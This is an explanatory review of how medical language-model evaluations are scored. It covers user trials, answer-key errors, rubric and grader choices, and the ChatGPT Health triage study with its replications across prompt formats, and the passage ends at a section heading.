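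A model can choose the correct answer but reason incorrectly. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked four open models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option in 108 questions from the Spanish exam for specialist training. Gemma 3 27B gave a faulty reason for rejecting a wrong option in 13% of its correct answers, and Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, did so in 38%. Asking for reasons also lowered accuracy, from 77% to 62% for Gemma and by 4 or 5 percentage points for the other three models.

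### When members of the public use a model

All of these tests give the model a complete question. The trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested what happens when people have to describe a problem themselves and decide what to do with the reply.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, the participant played a 20-year-old student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose among five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and list the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

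Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or a control group. The control group could use any help they would normally use at home, and most relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group contributed 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each. The table shows how often each model was right on its own, and how often it mentioned at least one relevant condition when talking to a participant.

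| Model | Right level of care, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in somewhat under half of cases.

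On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario but 68.6% of the time in conversation with participants, a drop of about 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in the participants' final answers.

Part of the first loss occurred because participants left out important information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain bleed in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

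The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate this gap. A response counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because models and users both had to choose one of five options. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56.3%, about 12 points above the best group of users. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users wasn't statistically significant.

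Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted the trial's results. First they used 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did. Neither test predicted well which scenarios people would find difficult, although with only ten scenarios per model, the trial could have missed a moderate relationship.

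This matters when interpreting other studies, because many "conversation" benchmarks use simulated patients. A simulated patient with the full scenario in its prompt can report symptoms that a real person might forget or consider irrelevant.

These results may be out of date, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August 21 and October 14, 2024, and none of the three models had a reasoning mode. They describe their results as a lower bound and expect newer models to do better on benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. A newer model could reduce the first loss by asking better follow-up questions, and the second by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Higher exam scores alone aren't evidence that it does either, so measuring how much has changed would require a new trial with users.

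The participants were also paid volunteers acting out symptoms they did not have. A person in real pain might describe it more fully or be too anxious to think clearly. The control group had the same limitation, so it affects the comparison between groups less than it affects the absolute figures. The trial could also have missed a small benefit, because with 600 responses per group, a difference in the level of care would have to be about 6 points to clearly exceed chance.

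In the trial by Bean and colleagues, three models from 2024 didn't help people choose the right level of care in ten scenarios, and people who used them were worse at naming the possible causes. The researchers go further than these results support when they write in their public summary that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment.

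### When doctors use a model

Access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Bean and colleagues cite, although doctors might be expected to benefit more because they know which details matter and can judge a model's suggestions. The review of 39 benchmarks describes the same result for GPT-4 and adds that the model had diagnosed better on its own.

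In both trials, people working with a model did worse than the model alone, probably for partly different reasons. Members of the public often didn't know what to tell the model. Bean and colleagues summarise earlier research suggesting that doctors often struggle to judge an AI system's recommendations and combine them with their own assessment. A doctor who rejects a correct suggestion loses the benefit of the model's accuracy, but being willing to reject suggestions also protects patients when the model is wrong.

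Two trials can't establish how large this loss usually is. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and doctors have had much more practice with such tools since 2024. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of clinicians working with models, describes the evidence as preliminary, highly uncertain and dependent on context. It recommends trials at several hospitals, within doctors' normal work, that measure errors and safety in the same way.

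The trial by Bean and colleagues and the trial by Goh and colleagues both used written cases, so neither could show whether access to a model improves patients' health. Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim such an improvement for any of the systems in the NYU comparison, including those that scored above 90% on MedQA.

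## How the answers are graded

Even after a team has collected a model's answers, its choice of marking rule can move the accuracy figure by 40 points.

### Reference answers and their errors

Doctors often disagree about the right answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall, but only 48% on borderline cases with abnormal cells. If a study grades a model against one pathologist's reading, the model can lose points on such cases for an answer that many other pathologists would have given.

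Exam answer keys also contain errors. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google had at least three US physicians answer each of the 1,273 test questions in MedQA and check the key. A committee of three agreed unanimously that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% probably had a wrong key, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. Together, these make up about 7% of the test if no question had two of these faults. When a majority vote was enough to call a question faulty, the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

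Some faults in the questions and answer keys are obvious. Physicians working on *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, identified MedQA questions that depend on a missing ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) or a missing summary. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example of a wrong answer key from another exam set, MedExQA. The question asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The correct answer is the fifth, but a model gets the point only if it chooses the ninth.

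Errors in the answer key matter little for a model that scores 60%, but a lot for the best models. Suppose a model gives the medically correct answer to 97% of questions, and the key is wrong for 2.9% of questions, equally often for easy and hard ones. The model then loses about 2.9 points for its own mistakes and another 2.8 for correct answers marked wrong, so about half of its apparent errors are errors in the key.

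OpenEvidence's Darwin model has a perfect MedQA score, which looks odd if 2.9% of the answer keys are wrong. A model would then have to give about 37 wrong answers to score 100% on the full test. Darwin may have learned the key from its training data, OpenEvidence may have used a corrected version of the test, or the physicians who judged those keys wrong may have been mistaken about some of them.

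Disputed keys are more common among the questions that good models get wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians worked through 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had missed according to the key. They could look things up and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 of the questions, neither clinician arrived at the key's answer. Some of these keys may still be right, because some of the questions may be hard, and the clinicians had trained in UK practice while MedQA assumes US practice.

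Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys of 612 exam questions, mostly ones that leading models disagreed on or that all twelve tested models had missed. A second automated reviewer, told to defend the key, still rejected 125 keys. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but hardly changed the ranking. Faulty keys may therefore distort accuracy figures more than comparisons between models.

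On 94 questions, all twelve models were marked wrong, but at least eight chose the same answer. The audit faulted the answer key on 59 of these. The models may have been right, but the auditor is also a language model and may share their mistakes. Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the flagged questions so that clinicians can check them.

Calculated reference answers can also be wrong. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated audit flagged 26.6% of the test items in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, as likely errors. Some reference answers used values extracted incorrectly from the patient's note, and others combined the values wrongly. Some notes lacked the necessary information, so a model that correctly declined to calculate would have been marked wrong.

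### The first diagnosis or any diagnosis in a list

Many studies of diagnosis ask the model for a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k entries, so it never falls as k increases.

The Gemini paper reports that Med-Gemini, a 2024 medical version of Google's model, put the correct diagnosis first in 30.7% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (top-1 accuracy) and somewhere in its list of ten in 72.3% (top-10 accuracy). Two teams could therefore report very different accuracy for the same answers, depending on which measure they chose.

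The choice of rule also affects comparisons between systems. AMIE, an earlier Google system, scored 29.2% for the first diagnosis and 59.1% for the list, so Med-Gemini leads it by 1.5 points on the first diagnosis and 13.2 points on the list.

Which rule is more useful depends on who reads the list. A doctor can order tests to narrow down ten possibilities and may welcome a reminder of one low on the list, but the trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that patients usually can't narrow the list down. Top-10 accuracy would therefore greatly overstate how much an answer helps them.

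### Partial credit and cut-offs

Benchmarks differ in how they score an answer that gets only some parts of a task right. *InclusionMed* (2026) runs several current benchmarks, each under its own rules. HealthBench Professional gives partial credit. PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint, and InclusionMed's own set of diagnostic cases counts only answers the grader rated perfect.

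Suppose a case has ten checkpoints and a model has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. The model would score 95% on average with partial credit, but about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if it had to pass all ten checkpoints to get any credit for a case. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, uses a compromise in which an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least ten criteria.

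If graders use a scale, someone has to choose the lowest score that counts as accurate. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports several measures for the same answers by models from 2026 to patients' questions about respiratory problems, with 150 answers per model.

| Measure | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
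| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Highest accuracy score (4 on a scale from 0 to 4) | 64.7% | 56.0% | 47.3% |
| Major factual error | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |

ChatGPT-5.5's error rate is 2.7% if only major factual errors count, 12.0% if every unacceptable answer counts, and 35.3% if anything short of the highest accuracy score counts. The ranking of the three models is the same under all three definitions.

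The error rate can be zero if only potentially harmful advice counts as an error. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on questions about a wrist injury and found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers (18.2%), but none met its criterion for potentially harmful advice.

### How HealthBench awards points

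A rubric replaces a single right-or-wrong judgment with many smaller ones. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* reports that these contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, positive for something a good answer should contain or do and negative for something it should avoid.

The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points for the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the largest total it could have earned, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out in pseudocode. If w_j is the number of points for criterion j, and z_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

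s = Σ_j w_j z_j / Σ_j max(w_j, 0)

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, so each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

Suppose the 58-year-old man whose chest gets tight on the stairs receives two answers. Answer A correctly tells him that chest tightness that comes with effort and stops with rest is typical of angina, which means the heart muscle isn't getting enough blood, but it includes nothing else. Answer B tells him to call an ambulance and gives other useful advice, but also makes a false statement about how a heart drug works. The rubric below is invented.

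| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency care now | +10 | No | Yes |
| Explains that his heart may be the cause | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +5 | No | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that would mean he is getting worse | +4 | No | Yes |
| Asks about earlier heart disease and medicines | +4 | No | No |
| Makes a false medical statement | −6 | No | Yes |

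The positive points add up to 30. Answer A earns 7 of them, or 23%. Answer B earns 26 and loses 6, for a total of 20, or 67%. A grader who looked only for factual errors would pass A and fail B.

There is a good argument for marking answer A down, since a man who reads it may stay at home. But a score of 58% on HealthBench doesn't mean that 42% of the model's answers were wrong, and the model may have said nothing false. The score also depends on what the physicians chose to include in the rubric. Answer A would have scored higher if they had valued brevity or expected the man to ask a follow-up question.

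Researchers can change the result by leaving out some criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. In an additional analysis, it removed criteria about seeking or referring to care from both the points earned and the points available. Without the emergency care criterion, answer A in the invented example would score 7 out of 20, or 35%, and answer B would score 10 out of 20, or 50%, so B's lead would shrink from 43 percentage points to 15.

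Published descriptions of the formula also differ in how they treat negative scores. In the pseudocode, any answer below zero counts as zero. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single conversation can have a negative score. For HealthBench Professional, *InclusionMed* applies the lower limit of zero only to the final average. If one answer scores 80% and another −40%, the average is 40% under the first rule and 20% under the other two. A model that usually answers well but occasionally gives dangerous answers therefore scores higher under the first rule.

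### How doctors grade

Most medical studies that rely on human graders use a much simpler procedure than HealthBench. Yang, Ko and Woo reviewed 71 of them in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, published in August 2026. The studies date from 2023 to July 2025, and all but one tested ChatGPT. Panels usually had five or fewer members, most often clinicians from a single specialty. They commonly graded on a five-point scale or with a rubric the researchers had made themselves.

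The review sorts what the panels measured into accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, but the studies' own terms and definitions varied considerably. Accuracy could mean that an answer was factually correct, that it followed a guideline, or that its sources were valid. Five studies didn't define their measures. Only 12 of the 71 studies assessed whether an answer could cause harm, so most of the studies could not have separated dangerous mistakes from trivial ones.

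With so few graders, a study's result depends partly on who they are. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments that 186 physicians had made for HealthBench. Differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, but this was a variance of 0.0043, or a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. If a single physician graded a whole study, the result could easily be 10 points higher or lower than with another physician, and adding more questions wouldn't reduce that difference. With five physicians grading every answer, the standard deviation of their average would be about 3 points. Graders in small studies may differ more than this, because the HealthBench physicians at least shared a set of written criteria.

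A single grader can also overlook mistakes. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) re-examined 124 sections of chatbot answers on which a model grader and the original human labels disagreed. Some of the errors that only the model had flagged were minor or barely medical, but others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test. The paper concludes that benchmarks may undercount factual errors if one person labels each answer once.

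### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. But if both of them pass nearly everything, they will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

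Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Physicians who looked for faulty reasoning steps in *MedPRMBench* (2026) agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69, which implies chance agreement of about 51%. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort rubric criteria into types, the models agreed 80% of the time, but chance agreement was 65%, so kappa (in a version for more than two graders) was only 0.43.

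In the HealthBench data, two physicians judging whether an answer met a criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Overall, 77% of verdicts were "met", and two graders who said "met" at random that often would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65% of cases. That gives a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of roughly 0.37. Agreement can also be modest outside chatbot grading. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a kappa of 0.28 for diagnoses of major depression in trials of the American psychiatric manual.

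Physicians disagreed more about emergency referrals (25.8%) than about whether an answer expressed the right amount of uncertainty (19.2%). The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Clearer test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variance. Most of the disagreement was specific to individual cases, and neither the physicians' specialties nor the wording of the criteria explained much of it.

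### Language models as graders

HealthBench has too many criteria for physicians to check by hand for every new model, so its standard grader is GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was in the same range as physicians' agreement with each other, 55% to 75%. This range is probably on a different measure from the 78% above.

HealthBench's own measure is the macro F1 score. For the verdict "met", F1 is

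F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of times the grader and the physician both gave the verdict "met", FP is the number of times only the grader did, and FN is the number of times only the physician did. The same formula gives an F1 for "not met", and macro F1 is the average of the two. Averaging lowers the score of a grader that never gives the rarer verdict. A program that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

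*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives agreement figures of 0.71 for GPT-4.1, 0.65 for the average physician and 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer Chinese model. GPT-4.1 agreed with individual physicians more than they agreed with one another. This doesn't make it a better judge than a physician, because a grader that always gives the most typical verdict will match more people than someone with personal habits and opinions, though that verdict can still be wrong.

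A grader with a good F1 can still be biased. Random grading mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of criteria, but a slightly too lenient grader raises every model's score, and a bias towards a certain writing style would favour some models over others. This is a reason for caution when comparing scores from papers that use different graders under the same benchmark name. *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* names GPT-4.

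### Two headlines about consumer questions

Two figures on how well chatbots answer the public's health questions circulated widely in 2026. Houston (2026), in the Irish Times article *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, wrote that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". Yesil (2026), in *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries*, wrote that chatbots fail to answer accurately nearly 24% of the time.

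The first figure comes from *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* by Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (*BMJ Open*, 2026). The second comes from *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* by Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), who presented it at a conference in June 2026.

| | Tiller and colleagues | Mingole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test date | February 2025 | Autumn 2024 |
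| Models | Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT | Gemini 1.5 Pro (140 answers), GPT-3.5 (40), GPT-4o (26) and Llama 3 8B (6) |
| Questions | 50 per chatbot, which the researchers designed to provoke bad advice | 212 real or imagined questions from 34 people in a university contest |
| Graders | Two experts per topic | One physician per answer |
| Definition of an error | Could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm | Validity below 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 |
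| Result | 19.6% highly problematic, 30% somewhat problematic | 23.8% inaccurate |

The model versions for Tiller and colleagues come from *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026), which lists ChatGPT as version 3.5. That version is doubtful if Tiller's team used the ordinary website, because *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, which tested free chatbots at about the same time, lists GPT-4o as the model behind ChatGPT.

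Tiller and colleagues chose topics where misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They asked, for example, whether 5G causes cancer and which supplements are best for overall health. BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, acknowledges that this approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

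Mingole and colleagues wanted everyday questions, but their contest also shaped what people asked. It offered prizes for the submissions with the best answers and another prize for those with the most harmful answers. About a third of the entries came from participants posing as medical professionals with a simulated case, so the result isn't based only on questions patients would ask.

Press coverage introduced further errors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) reported that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, but 19.6% is the share of all 250 answers that were highly problematic. Among the 124 problematic answers, the share was 40% (49 answers). The BMJ Group release attributes 29 highly problematic answers to Grok, which would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots, although the abstract reports no significant overall difference between the five.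 The abstract's z-score of 2.07 for Grok corresponds to about 15 highly problematic answers, so the release's figure of 29 probably includes somewhat problematic ones.

Penn State's press release on the contest, *Calling Doctor GPT*, states that the models' error rate was roughly double that of human physicians. No physicians answered the contest questions, so the study can't support this comparison.

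### What could explain the two figures

The similarity between the headline figures of 19.6% and 23.8% means little, because the first counts only the worst answers and the second counts every answer below a pass mark. The difference between them is about 4 percentage points, roughly one standard error for samples of 250 and 212 answers. If all problematic answers count, the first figure rises to 49.6%, and chance can't explain the resulting gap of 26 points.

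The definition of an error could account for most of that gap. Mingole and colleagues counted a validity score of 3, which their scale labels "average", as accurate. The physicians gave 34% of the answers a 4 and 22% a 5. If the pass mark had been 4, about 44% of the answers would have counted as inaccurate instead of 24%. The physicians rated harm separately, and about 33% of the answers scored 3 or higher on that scale. A journalist could have used this figure to report that the contest answers were more dangerous than those in *BMJ Open*.

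In another study of patients' questions, Draelos and colleagues also found that the error rate depended on what counted as an error. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that, depending on the model, 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers in that study were problematic, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe.

In the study by Tiller and colleagues, open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If open and closed questions were equally common, 32% of the answers to open questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones. Because the same chatbots answered both kinds, this is fairly good evidence that a question's format affects the result, though the open questions may also have covered harder subject matter. Results also varied by topic and were best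 on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition.

The choice of model may explain part of the gap, but neither study can show how much. In the contest, 15% of GPT-4o's answers were inaccurate, compared with 26% of Gemini's and three of Llama's six. But participants chose both the model and the question, so GPT-4o may have received easier questions. Because Gemini supplied two thirds of the answers, the overall figure mostly reflects Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance. The test dates are only a few months apart and probably matter less than the model versions.

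The effects of the remaining differences can't be separated, because the studies used different questions and different graders. Tiller and colleagues used provocative questions, different models and stricter definitions. Any of these could have raised the error rate, as could a panel that graded more harshly than the physicians in the contest. If each panel used its own rules to grade the other study's answers, the results would show how much of the gap comes from grading, and nobody would have to retest the old models.

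## One triage study repeated under different formats

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its ChatGPT feature for health questions. Two days later, a team led by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing whether it directs people to the right level of care. They reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies.

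Ramaswamy and colleagues released their test cases, and other teams have since used them to test other models and formats. The under-triage rates those teams found for the same four emergency vignettes range from almost zero to about 50%, depending on the model and the format.

### Where the 52% comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They varied four details in each of the 60 vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and an anchoring statement, such as a friend saying it's nothing serious. Each detail had two settings, which makes 16 variants per vignette and 960 responses overall.

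Every prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence level and exactly one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

The prompt also told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians set the reference answers. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, for example C or D for a suspected blood clot in the leg. The emergency figure covers only the four vignettes for which D was the single correct answer. These describe two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each vignette had 16 variants, which gave 64 responses in total. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of them and D in the rest.

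The supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues breaks this down by vignette. The last row below combines its counts.

| Responses counted | Below D | Under-triage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 94% |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 31% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0% |
| All four (the published figure) | 33 of 64 | 52% |
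| All four plus textbook emergencies | 33 of 192 | 17% |

The textbook emergencies, which were added during peer review, were a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. The researchers ran this test on January 27, more than two weeks after the main one, so the model may have changed in between.

It makes sense to report the harder cases separately because, as Ramaswamy argues in Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), clinical judgment often matters most when the danger isn't immediately obvious. But the release also states that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians judged to need emergency care, which is true only if the textbook emergencies are excluded. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among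 its users, because the researchers chose the scenarios themselves instead of sampling real emergencies.

The 64 responses also contain less information than responses about 64 different patients would. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but it assumes independent cases, and the study had only two patients. If the study had included one more emergency in the same 32 versions, the error rate would have fallen to 34% if ChatGPT Health got them all right, or risen to 68% if it got them all wrong.

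### What the reviewers objected to

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports with the researchers' replies. One reviewer didn't find the prompts representative of what a real patient would write, and suggested letting the model answer freely and then assigning its answers to the four levels.

Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used a single template and tested no alternatives. They said they chose the forced letter deliberately, because it gives every response a clear category and leaves less room for subjective interpretation. But they added a limitation to the paper, acknowledging that open-ended questions might produce more hedged advice with several contingencies.

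They also argued that their test was, if anything, too easy, because the vignettes were complete and well organised, while real people leave things out. If ChatGPT Health misses half of the emergencies under good conditions, it is unlikely to do better with a confused message. In support, the published paper cites Bean and colleagues' trial with members of the public.

This argument is reasonable, but the study's own data don't fully support it. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the ketoacidosis patient in 5 of 16 responses when it had his laboratory results and in none when it had only his symptoms. In some of the five, it described his normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. So a more complete message can also give a model more reasons to reassure the patient.

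The explanations that came with the letters may be the researchers' best evidence. In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis responses that chose C, it named early or mild ketoacidosis but still didn't send the patient to the emergency room. Since the explanations fit the letters, the forced choice probably didn't turn clear emergency advice into a C.

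In the second round, the same reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that the study didn't amount to 960 separate tests of the model if the variants hardly changed its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed, and added that nobody had tested whether the failure extends to other acute conditions. Another reviewer thought the title, which referred to "under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence", was too general for a test of one product, and the team replaced it.

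OpenAI's objection was similar to the reviewers'. A spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

### Two replications that point in opposite directions

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the effect of format in two studies, both reported in the October 2026 version of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

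The first study used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models scored 63.6% on average with exam-style constraints and 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. The difference was much larger in an experiment with a single asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per model and format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

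| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (24%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 (0%) | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 |

Other constraints mattered much less. In a smaller test on an asthma case and a ketoacidosis case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 5 of 10 runs when it had to answer with a letter. Adding a word limit or a ban on clarifying questions did not change that number, while allowing free-text answers raised it to 10.

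Because of these results, the first versions of the paper were titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. But the first study also contained evidence against such a simple conclusion. When the asthma patient sent a short message without measurements, all five models chose emergency care in all five runs each, even when forced to answer with a letter. So forcing a letter caused failures only when the case was presented in certain ways.

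For the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the 60 original vignettes and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested four formats:

- the exact original prompt
- the original prompt without its instructions on how to answer
- the same facts rewritten as a patient's message, with a free-text answer
- the rewritten message, with an instruction to reply with one letter only

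Two model graders assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels. The next table shows how often the models recommended the emergency room for the four vignettes behind the 52%, with ChatGPT Health's original results for comparison. Two numbers appear where the graders disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Answer instructions removed | Patient's message, free text | Patient's message, one letter |
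|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

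This time free text made the results look worse. The under-triage rate rose from 17% with the original prompt to 50% with a patient's message and a free-text answer, then fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same message with a letter. Accuracy over all 60 vignettes changed much less, from 81.8% with the original prompt to 78.7% with the patient's message and free text, and 84.4% with the same message and a letter.

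The 50% is close to the original 52% only by coincidence. When the ketoacidosis case lacked laboratory results, ChatGPT Health always sent the patient to the emergency room, while the six models' free-text answers often did not. When given the asthma patient's measurements, ChatGPT Health did much worse than the six models did in any format.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave their paper its current, more cautious title and now write that their earlier claim, that natural interaction "rescues" triage, doesn't hold in general. They suggest three reasons for the reversal. Some messages in the first study left out measurements, while the rewrites in the second kept every fact. The first study also removed the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the answer format together, so it couldn't separate their effects. In the second study, much of the apparent loss came from converting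 free text into a letter.

Which format is better also varies among smaller models. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three models with downloadable weights on the same 60 cases. Answering in free text instead of having to choose a letter raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models and lowered it by 10 points for the larger one. Accuracy also fell by 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B, though chance could explain that drop.

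The researchers then examined the models' internal activity. From the activity recorded while a model processed the patient's description, the researchers could tell almost perfectly whether the case was an emergency, and equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker when the model chose its answer letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how a model selects an answer, not how it reads the case. The evidence comes from small models, so the finding may not apply to the larger ones.

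### How same-day advice becomes a missed emergency

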